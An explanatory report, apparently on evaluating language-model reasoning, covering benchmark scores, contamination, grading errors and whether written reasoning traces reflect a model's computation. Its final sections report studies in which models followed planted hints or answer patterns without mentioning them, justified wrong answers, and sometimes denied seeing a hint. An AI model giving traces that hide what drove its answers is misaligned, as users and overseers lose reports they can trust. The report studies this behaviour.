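# Grading claims that language models reason: from accuracy scores to checked reasoning steps

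## What a claim about reasoning asserts, and the grades proposed for it

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Developers often announce a new one with a sentence such as "the model shows graduate-level reasoning, scoring 90%". The number measures the share of questions on a test that the model answered correctly. "Graduate-level reasoning" is an interpretation of how the model found those answers, and it needs separate evidence.

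In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* credited the model with "PhD-level reasoning" on the basis of two scores. Gemini 3 scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer by web search, and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2025) repeated the inference and attributed it to Google. OpenAI went further when it described the use of GPT-5.2 in science and mathematics. It took gains on benchmarks like FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, as a sign of "stronger general reasoning and abstraction" that carries over into coding, data analysis and experimental design.

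### Five claims in one sentence

A small problem makes it easier to see what such sentences might mean. GSM-Symbolic, a test made of school-style word problems, includes one about a 60-foot dolphin with 16 remoras attached to it, each 12 inches long. A quarter of the remoras leave. What percentage of the dolphin's length do the rest add up to? Twelve remoras remain, which makes 144 inches, or 12 feet, and 12 feet is 20% of 60. Someone who says that a model "reasons" about problems like this could be claiming any of the following:

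- The model solves them. It answers 20% here and gets most of the others right too.
- It writes out steps on the way to the answer, such as the count of remaining remoras and the conversion to feet.
- The steps are correct. This can fail even when the answer is right: a model could write that 12 times 12 is 124, call that 12 feet anyway, and finish at 20%.
- The answer depends on the steps. If an experimenter edits the text so that 15 remoras remain, and the model continues from there, it should now arrive at 25%.
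- The method carries over to changed problems. Given a 40-foot dolphin, the model should answer 30%.

A claim on the list doesn't always imply the ones above it. If a model miscounts, writes that 11 remoras remain and answers 18.3% as a result, its answer depends on its steps even though one of them is wrong. Another model might write a flawless derivation for an answer it had reached before writing the steps. Evidence for one claim therefore often doesn't settle the others, and a percentage of right answers is direct evidence only that the model solves the problems.

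### Benchmarks, scores and traces

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models. It can become less useful for this once many models score near the maximum. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists the three best scores on its *GPQA Diamond* results page as 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as of 1 September 2026. It has stopped running the test on new models because results have clustered near the top.

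The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which accepts a model's final answer only if it agrees with a reference answer. Someone therefore has to decide which spellings count. For a question whose answer is "TR", the trivia benchmark TriviaQA also accepts "T.R." and "Tr".

Pass@k is a more generous rule, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem per attempt would therefore score about 89% at pass@10. If a developer reports about 90% without stating k, readers can't tell whether the model is like that one or is right nine times out of ten on its first try. Scores also depend on which tools the model can use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 92.4% on GPQA Diamond with no tools,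 and 88.7% on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about scientific figures, with Python available.

A reasoning trace, or trace, is the intermediate material a model produces before its answer. Usually this is ordinary prose, which researchers call chain-of-thought. It can also be symbols, program code or tool calls, which are requests to another program such as a calculator or search engine. In the dolphin problem, the trace is the working and "20%" is the answer. Neither exact match nor pass@k evaluates the working.

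### Reasoning as a search that knows when to stop

An evaluator needs a definition of reasoning to decide whether a trace is evidence of it. For this purpose, a guide for researchers published in May 2026 defines reasoning as a search through intermediate states in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the input. A state is what the solver has established so far. Several moves are possible from each state, and the solver has to pick one that suits the problem and recognize when the work is done.

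The dolphin problem needs a short chain of arithmetic. A problem from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, is naturally solved by splitting it into two cases. Twelve letters, A to L, are randomly paired, each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The solver must find the probability that the last word contains G. There are 10,395 possible pairings. G is the first letter of the last word in 1,800 of them and the second letter in 120, so the probability is 1,920/10,395, or 128/693. The dolphin problem needs no such split, so the steps depend on the input in the sense that a solver that applied one fixed routine to both problems would fail at least one of them.

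Under this definition, a procedure that does the same fixed amount of work on every question does not count as reasoning, however accurate it is. The guide applies this to language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. In the designs that scale well on current hardware, the work behind any single token has limited depth, so a model has to carry out a longer chain of dependent steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This is one reason to look at traces. Another is that outside researchers often cannot inspect a leading model's internal workings but may be able to read what it wrote. The guide allows that reasoning can happen internally, but it prefers traces because an evaluator can check them.

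The guide uses examples to distinguish reasoning from memorization and comprehension, which can also produce right answers on the same tests. Memorization is enough for the TriviaQA question "What are the international registration letters of a vehicle from Turkey?", since a model only needs to have stored "TR". Comprehension is an immediate grasp of what something means. One example, from a large collection of varied tasks called BIG-bench, asks whether the statement "Wayne Rooney beat the buzzer" is plausible. It is not, since Rooney played soccer and "beat the buzzer" is a basketball term. That answer could also be spelled out as two facts and a comparison, so the border between comprehension and reasoning is not sharp. The guide attributes the contrast to philosophers from Aristotle onward. For John Locke, the mind sees at once that white is not black, and it reasons when it needs intermediate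 ideas to connect two others.

The distinction matters for announced scores because a single benchmark can mix all these abilities. The guide places questions from Humanity's Last Exam under each of its headings. A question about which man, as the novelist Kurt Vonnegut noted, looks like a porcupine in all the pictures (Saint Sebastian) counts as memorization. A question about which property of a neural network determines its best parameters under a certain theory counts as comprehension, and one about the smallest number of labeled points that a particular classifier needs counts as reasoning. Google's 37.5% is a score over the whole exam, so it combines recall of art history with multi-step derivation.

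Even a sorted list of questions would not settle the matter, because the same question can call on different abilities in different models. A model that was trained on the dolphin problem may remember "20%". Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination, and it can make a question meant to test reasoning test memory instead.

### The quality of a process and the quality of its product

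The idea of judging how a decision was made separately from how well it turned out is older than language models. This report takes it from Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology and thought the two fields used the word "rational" differently. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) calls behavior substantively rational when it suits the given goals within the given constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

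Simon's example was finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Once the prices, the contents of the foods and the requirements are fixed, there is a single substantively rational answer, and anyone can check a proposed diet against it without knowing how it was found. Procedural rationality concerns how the solver found the diet, and whether that method was a good one given the time and computing power available. Easy choices reveal almost nothing about procedure. Simon observed that if you offer someone either a quarter or a dime, you can predict the choice and still learn little about the person's thinking.

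A score can leave out the information needed to explain it, as one experiment shows. People watched a random sequence of symbols, 70% X and 30% O, and tried to predict each next symbol. The best policy is to say X every time, which is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did this. People looked for a pattern and ended up guessing X about as often as it appeared, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An experimenter who kept only the 58% score would know that people did worse than they could have, but would need the sequence of guesses to explain why.

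Simon's account of expert chess players comes close to the definition of reasoning as search. In his account, an expert rarely examines as many as 100 branches of the enormous tree of possible moves, chooses which ones to follow, and stops on finding a move that is good enough. This includes both parts of the later definition, choosing the next step and deciding to stop. In a lecture two years after the essay, *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) complained that economics had attended largely to the results of choice and too little to the process, and he credited artificial intelligence research with part of the recent progress on that process.

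Researchers who evaluate language models have since made the same distinction. Mondorf and Plank's survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) separates reasoning performance, which concerns outcomes, from reasoning behavior, which covers what a system does and expresses while working on a task, and the underlying mechanisms. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) warn against confusing a process with its product. They use "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning mechanism, and they argue that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist. Slides for a later version of the paper, *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), quote Simon on the two kinds of rationality. Lawrence and Maasch define reasoning as the exact application of rules, which the system may have learned. The May 2026 guide defines it differently, so researchers who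 agree that process matters still disagree about what the process is.

Simon's distinction also does not fit the checking of traces perfectly. He considered a procedure good if it found decent solutions with an acceptable amount of effort. A trace can be correct in every line and still solve the problem inefficiently, and a sensible rule of thumb can be hard to write out as a series of checkable steps.

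### The proposed levels

The guide bases its grading scheme for published claims on the separation of process from product. The scheme has three levels, numbered 0 to 2, and two recommended additions that are not levels.

| Grade | What the evaluator reports | What the report can support |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, outcome-only | How often final answers are correct | The model performs the task at this rate |
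| Level 1, trace-present | Level 0 results plus the traces, without testing them | The model writes out steps |
| Level 2, trace-verified | Level 0 results plus a measure of whether the steps are correct | The steps are correct at the measured rate |
| Addition: faithfulness | How often a deliberate change to the trace changes the answer as expected | The answer depends on the trace |
| Addition: halting | Accuracy under several limits on steps or tokens | How much working the model needs to reach right answers |

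For a Level 0 claim, the evaluator should state the prompt format, the number of attempts, the maximum output length, any tools, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Without these details, two accuracy figures may not be comparable. "PhD-level reasoning" is a Level 0 claim, based on the evidence Google cited for it. OpenAI also used Level 0 evidence, but it went beyond a Level 0 claim by inferring general abstraction from benchmark gains.

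At Level 1, an evaluator can measure features such as the length of the traces or the number of tool calls. Under the guide, authors should present this as trace reporting and not claim that the traces are correct, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer.

Level 2 requires a checker, which decides whether each step passes. It might be a calculator, a program that verifies formal proofs, or a replay of the model's tool calls. Where no mechanical check exists, the guide allows another language model to apply a written rubric. The result earns the same level, but under the guide authors should treat it as weaker evidence. The evaluator then summarizes the results, for instance as the share of steps that pass or the share of traces with no failing step.

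The guide recommends the two additions "whenever feasible", so a report can reach Level 2 without either. Readers of such a report would learn that the written steps withstand checking, but not whether the model used them.

One of the five claims, that a method carries over to changed problems, has no row in the table. OpenAI made this claim for GPT-5.2, and none of the levels or additions tests it directly. The guide comes closest when it recommends that benchmark builders release a program that generates new problems of the same type, so that evaluators don't have to rely on a fixed set that may already have leaked into training data.

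The scheme is a proposal in the guide's appendix, not an adopted standard. Other researchers with the same complaint about accuracy have developed quite different evaluations. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2025) treats reasoning as a dialectical exchange and scores how well a model moves from a thesis and its antithesis to a synthesis. Under this method, GPT-5-chat lost more than 40 points out of 100 on GSM, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. Such a result concerns the reasoning process, but it would be hard to place on the guide's scale because the method neither checks individual steps nor tests whether the answer depends on them.

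Some benchmarks offer no way to verify a trace or otherwise examine the process. The guide also recommends describing these as evaluations of task performance and no longer presenting them as strong evidence of reasoning.

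## What an accuracy score alone can support

A Level 0 report contains the share of final answers that were right and, if the evaluator was careful, the test conditions. It can be almost worthless or fairly strong evidence about how the model reached those answers, depending on what other procedures could have produced the same score.

### Why one score fits several procedures

Different procedures can give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model reasoned. A model can get the dolphin problem right by working it out, by remembering the answer, or by guessing a round number because questions like this usually have one. Accuracy records only whether the answer matched the key, so all three procedures would get the same mark, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the mark which one the model used. The same is true of a whole test if the procedures would earn similar scores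 on it. For this reason, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), the guide that proposed the three levels, calls accuracy an "underdetermined proxy for reasoning."

The proviso that the procedures would earn similar scores often fails. A model that remembers answers, for example, should do badly on questions it has never seen. Accuracy can therefore be evidence about process. The strength of that evidence depends on how differently the candidate procedures would have scored, and it can be worked out as a probability.

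### How far a score should move belief

Suppose that before the test an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model derives its answers and that it relies on a shortcut, meaning a way to the right answer that skips the reasoning the task was meant to require. The test is old and public. A deriving model would score this high with probability 0.9, and a shortcut model with probability 0.8. Once the high score is in, the probability that the model derives its answers is

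(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The evaluator has learned almost nothing about whether the model reasons. Now suppose the questions are freshly generated, so that a shortcut model would score this high with probability only 0.3. The same calculation then puts the probability that the model reasons at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

These probabilities are invented, but they show that the ratio between them determines how much a high score should change a belief. The ratio is 1.125 on the old test and 3 on the new one. The final probability also depends on the prior, so someone who gave derivation only a 20% chance beforehand would end at 43% after the same success on fresh questions. A low score on the fresh questions would have been even more informative than a high one, because it would have lowered a 50% prior to 12.5%.

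Two Level 0 reports with identical accuracy can therefore differ a lot in strength. To judge one, an evaluator has to check whether something has shifted either probability. Contamination and guessable formats make it likelier that a shortcut scores well. Wrong answer keys and badly chosen settings make it less likely that a sound derivation does. (The division into two kinds of model is itself a simplification, since a real model may derive some answers and recall others, and its score averages over both.)

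### Test questions in the training data

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two forms of contamination. In the more severe form, the training data contain test questions or near copies of them. In the milder form, the data contain many other examples of the same task. A model that has seen three grade-school word problems may have to work out the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one by following a familiar pattern.

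OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents severe contamination. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real issues in open-source software, and a model has to write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the official fix, including line numbers. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could do something similar for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned in its trace both the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

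Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses questions that pose the same task in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such "semantic duplicates" in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

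Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. After training on duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, Olmo 3 gained about 20 percentage points on that half and about as much on the other half, which it had not practiced. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, the gain on unpracticed questions was still 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles did not rise. They call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark but not at the broader skill. The detective test is a weak control, however, because Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on it, so a real improvement might not have shown. The gains on unpracticed questions are the firmer result. They undermine the assumption that keeping part of a benchmark secret makes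 that part safe, since a shortcut holds up better on new questions of a familiar type than on those of an unfamiliar type.

### Regenerated and altered questions

GSM-Symbolic, the source of the dolphin problem, was an early attempt to avoid contamination by generating questions. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates, each with 50 versions that differ in names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found that accuracy fell consistently on the new versions, and suggested that the models had limited ability to reason logically.

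That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again. Because fifty versions of one problem are not independent evidence, they used a statistical model that gives each problem its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder whether or not a model has memorized anything. After adjusting for this, half of the remaining changes were no longer significant. A small drop could easily go undetected with only 100 original problems to compare against, so the other 12 models may also have been affected. Still, the reanalysis shows that a drop on altered questions needs further checks before anyone interprets it as a failure of reasoning.

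Later variants changed more than names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) altered the meaning of the problems, and accuracy fell across models, with the largest drops when changes in meaning were combined with other alterations. These drops are also ambiguous, because a problem with a new meaning may be harder.

Another approach is to use questions recently written for some other purpose. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one, which suggests contamination of the older contest. Eight of the 2025 problems also closely resembled problems already online. By 2026, scores on recent contests were very high. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report from the same project, gives GPT-5.5 97% on the 2026 AIME. The contest took place in February and OpenAI published the model's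 system card in April, so the dates alone do not rule out exposure to the problems.

### Questions a model can answer without reading them

The options in a multiple-choice test can give away the answer, even if the question was not in the model's training data. An evaluator can test for this by hiding the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did so with 12 models and three benchmarks in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and all the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the options alone.

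One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the four options, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine. Its stated reason was that the others belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model incorrectly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

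When the question was withheld, the models often tried to work out what it was. In a sample of their correct ARC answers that used this strategy, the reconstructed question matched the original 83% of the time. Doing that takes knowledge and some inference, though not the inference the question was written to test. A high score without the question is therefore a reason to examine a benchmark's items, but not proof that a model cheats when it is also given the question.

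Adding answer options doesn't prevent models from choosing correct answers without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, where each question has ten options, with both the question and its image hidden. It proposes having models write their own answers and then comparing these with the reference answer.

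### Wrong answer keys and strict graders

The checks so far look for reasons a score might be too high. Scores can also be too low, and recent physics scores were much too low. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks and decide why a model's answer had been marked wrong. Of 308 such cases, the physicists attributed 194 to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grading, and 19 to the model.

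Some of the grading errors were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6). The answer key gave √6·P/18, which is equal, but the grading program compared only the form of the two expressions and gave no credit. Other questions had no single right answer. One asked for the energy of a system of interacting spins without saying which of two common conventions applied, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four.

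GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy rose steeply once the reviewers had corrected the grading and had repaired or dropped the faulty questions:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt (research-style problems) | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

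Of these three increases, the one on CMT-Benchmark is more convincing than the one on HLE-Physics. For HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, and they discarded 86 of them. Removing 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise its score from 47.3% of 202 questions to about 82% of 116. Discarding broken questions is fair, but nobody looked for equally broken ones among the questions the model had passed. For CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers examined questions regardless of how the model had answered, kept 49 of the 50, repaired 29 of those, and used the same grader before and after the review.

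Even when a model's final answer is truly wrong, its derivation can be mostly sound. A question about vacuum diagrams in HLE-Physics asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. These attempts get the same accuracy score as incorrect guesses.

A single benchmark can contain some errors that raise scores and others that lower them, and there is no reason to expect these to cancel out. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. So models had gained points for remembering fixes and lost points for writing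 correct ones. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, including some whose tests let incomplete fixes pass, and withdraws the recommendation.

### Settings and chance

A score also depends on how the evaluator ran the model. Each detail that the guide lists for reporting can change a comparison. In the corrected HLE-Physics results, GPT-5.6-Sol is 14 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6-Sol had tools and Gemini did not, so readers cannot attribute the gap to the models alone. Evaluators should also state their grading method and the reasoning effort, a setting on many recent models that controls how much they work before answering.

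Prompt format can change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its rankings of models with those in HELM, an older collection of results. The two agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation was only 0.25 on four others, where models write a free answer and a program looks for an exact match. This is probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not.

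An accuracy score also depends partly on luck. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 percentage points. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one extra right answer adds more than 3 points, and a new record on such a test may come from a single lucky answer. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that scores still varied from run to run with the temperature set to zero, and that a comparison based on single runs could put the weaker model first.

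Official guidance is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments on a first draft of recommended practices until the end of March 2026. A companion announcement, NIST's *New Report*, warns that common ways of analyzing benchmark results can produce wrong estimates of uncertainty or conflate different notions of performance.

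### What benchmarks labeled "reasoning" measure

A score that passes all these checks may still not measure reasoning. Psychologists face the same difficulty with personality tests. They want a test to have construct validity, which is the degree to which its score is evidence about the thing the test is named for.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Exact match scoring was used at least in part by 81.3%. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

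A benchmark's questions can test a narrower ability than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME. Students take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. When an ability has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating in advance what does not count, for instance that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

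Desai and colleagues used 56 benchmarks and 53 models to test whether labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" mark different abilities. If they do, a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark should predict its rank on another reasoning benchmark better than it predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark. In general, it did not. In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. One social bias benchmark, BBQ, seemed to be in the wrong category. It includes items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons poorly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely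 than the other bias benchmarks.

These data do not establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. If some models are better than others at nearly everything, all the rankings will look alike whatever the benchmarks measure, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this. The concern is serious because Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a standard method for extracting underlying abilities from benchmark scores tends to recover little more than model size. The data do show that the word "reasoning" in a benchmark's name adds little information beyond the score.

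Some philosophers of science hold an argument-based account of validity, in which validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a benchmark score rather than to the benchmark itself. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with assumptions A. They ask researchers to define the inference first, specify the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then limit the inference to what the evidence supports.

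Google's claim of "PhD-level reasoning" for Gemini 3 is an example. The modest inference is that the model would correctly answer about 92% of further questions like those in GPQA Diamond. By Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, this holds if the test questions played no part in building the model, if they are a fair sample of such questions, and if there are enough of them. Inferring PhD-level reasoning also requires that the questions call for the kind of reasoning that people with doctorates do, and that a model would be unlikely to score 92% without doing any. This last requirement corresponds to the 0.8 or 0.3 in the probability example. The score alone can't establish it, so the inference needs separate evidence, such as a search of the training data or a run with the questions hidden.

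### Success on hard, unseen problems

Defenders of accuracy scores can reasonably answer that these worries fade when the problems are both hard and new. For the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, the MathArena team ran systems available at the time of the contest and had the official jury grade the results. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. The system could not have memorized solutions to problems that were not yet public. Previously unsolved problems provide even stronger evidence, and models have contributed to proofs of some of them, including computer-checked proofs. If a shortcut and a derivation are considered equally likely beforehand, and a shortcut would succeed 2% of the time and a derivation 90%, a success raises the probability that the model used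 a derivation from 50% to about 98%.

Results like these are strong evidence that the models do more than retrieve stored answers, but the scope of the ability is less clear. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a claim of competence covers every problem governed by the same rule, including larger instances and equivalent wordings, and a dozen competition problems cannot test all of that. The MuSR experiment also suggests that a practiced technique may work on a new problem that happens to resemble old ones.

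A right answer to a hard question also doesn't show that the argument behind it was sound. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the ArXivMath test asks for the final answers to questions drawn from recent research papers. The BrokenArXiv test takes statements from such papers, alters them to make them false, and asks for a proof. A model passes if it objects to the statement or reports that it has no proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 66% of the ArXivMath questions correctly but passed BrokenArXiv only 16% of the time, and otherwise gave purported proofs of the false statements. GPT-5.5 did much better, with 74% and 72%, but it still gave a purported proof of a false statement in more than a quarter of cases.

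The Putnam result is less open to this doubt because the jury graded written proofs and not just final answers. Its strength as evidence therefore comes partly from people having checked the steps, not from the outcome alone.

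## What a visible reasoning trace adds

The Putnam jury could judge more than the final answers because the systems had written out proofs. Most tests don't ask for a proof, but many models write pages of working before they answer. That working can help an evaluator see where a solution went wrong, which a score doesn't show.

### Why a model may need written steps

Another reason to look at traces is that a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps to produce each token. It produces a token in one forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the number of layers is the same for a short question and a long one.

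Nwadike and colleagues also formalize their definition of reasoning as search. The solver computes s₁ = f₁(x) from the input x, then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until a state sₖ meets a stopping condition H(x, sₖ). The number of steps, k, depends on the problem, but a fixed stack of layers can perform only a limited number of them.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists swaps of the cups, such as second with fifth, then first with third. One pass of a transformer, the design behind most language models, may well be enough to track the ball through six swaps, but probably not through 6,000. A single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input gets. Complexity theorists don't expect TC⁰ to include tracking the ball through arbitrarily long lists of swaps, although a patient person could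 do it.

A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results. It writes that the ball is now under the third cup, then uses that text in its next pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealized transformer allowed to write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any computation that takes t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

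The argument is about problems that grow without limit, but a test question has a fixed size. The dolphin problem takes about four operations. The theorem doesn't rule out that a model with dozens of layers does them all in the pass that produces "20%", which would make the written steps unnecessary. An evaluator therefore can't use the argument to show that a model needed its trace on a particular question.

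The argument also doesn't show that the words in a trace contribute to the answer in the way a reader would assume. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. This seems to require special conditions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an ordinary large model with dots instead of its own trace and found no improvement in accuracy on any of eight tasks.

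### What Level 1 evidence covers

The features of a trace that a Level 1 report may describe differ in how much they reveal.

A longer reasoning trace takes more computation, but it is risky to treat length as a measure of effort. In *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to stop treating traces as thoughts, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe a small transformer trained on complicated mazes. When they gave it grids with no walls, the model failed on these trivial problems and often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it ran out of room.

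The number of tool calls is stronger evidence, because each call leaves a record outside the model. A log showing that a calculator received 12 × 12 and returned 144 confirms that the call happened, while a line in the trace such as "I have checked this twice" leaves no such record. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism because calls must have a meaning outside the model. But a log doesn't show that the model used the result.

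Mentions of a method are the easiest part of a trace to over-interpret. An evaluator can report that 80% of the traces mention the Pythagorean theorem, but not that the model solved 80% of the problems with it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found some components inside the model that worked like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others that calculated. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as schoolchildren do. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a trace, but a trace could contain the same sentences.

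Reading traces reveals some problems without access to the model's internals. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the hypotenuse of a right triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 later and gets the right perimeter. Anyone who reads both lines can see that the 13 didn't come from the written calculation. However, a Level 1 report doesn't guarantee that anyone read them.

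Researchers often claim more than Level 1 allows. Barez and colleagues sorted 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the traces did not reflect the model's actual computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did. The overall share is approximate because GPT-4o did the sorting from excerpts. Ordinary users also give traces too much credit. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people who could not verify an answer trusted it more when they saw a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was right.

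### Planting a hint and looking for it in the trace

A trace can leave out something that changed the answer, and a reader can't tell this from the trace alone. Disclosure tests address this by planting an influence that the evaluator knows about. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual design. The evaluator asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say A. The evaluator then picks another option at random, say C, and asks again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." The test counts only the questions on which the model switches to C. For those, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the trace mentions the hint.

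If the model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those 200 traces mention the professor, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count toward the rate because there is no sign that the hint changed the answer.

The first well-known test of this kind, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, used a subtler cue. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team reordered the answer options in the prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed justifications for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. That same year, Lanham and colleagues instead cut traces short, which changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three tasks but more than 60% of the time on algebra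 problems.

Those models predate the ones that developers train to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of the newer kind by inserting an answer into the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes cases from the same experiments in which a model denied seeing any hint even though its answer followed one.

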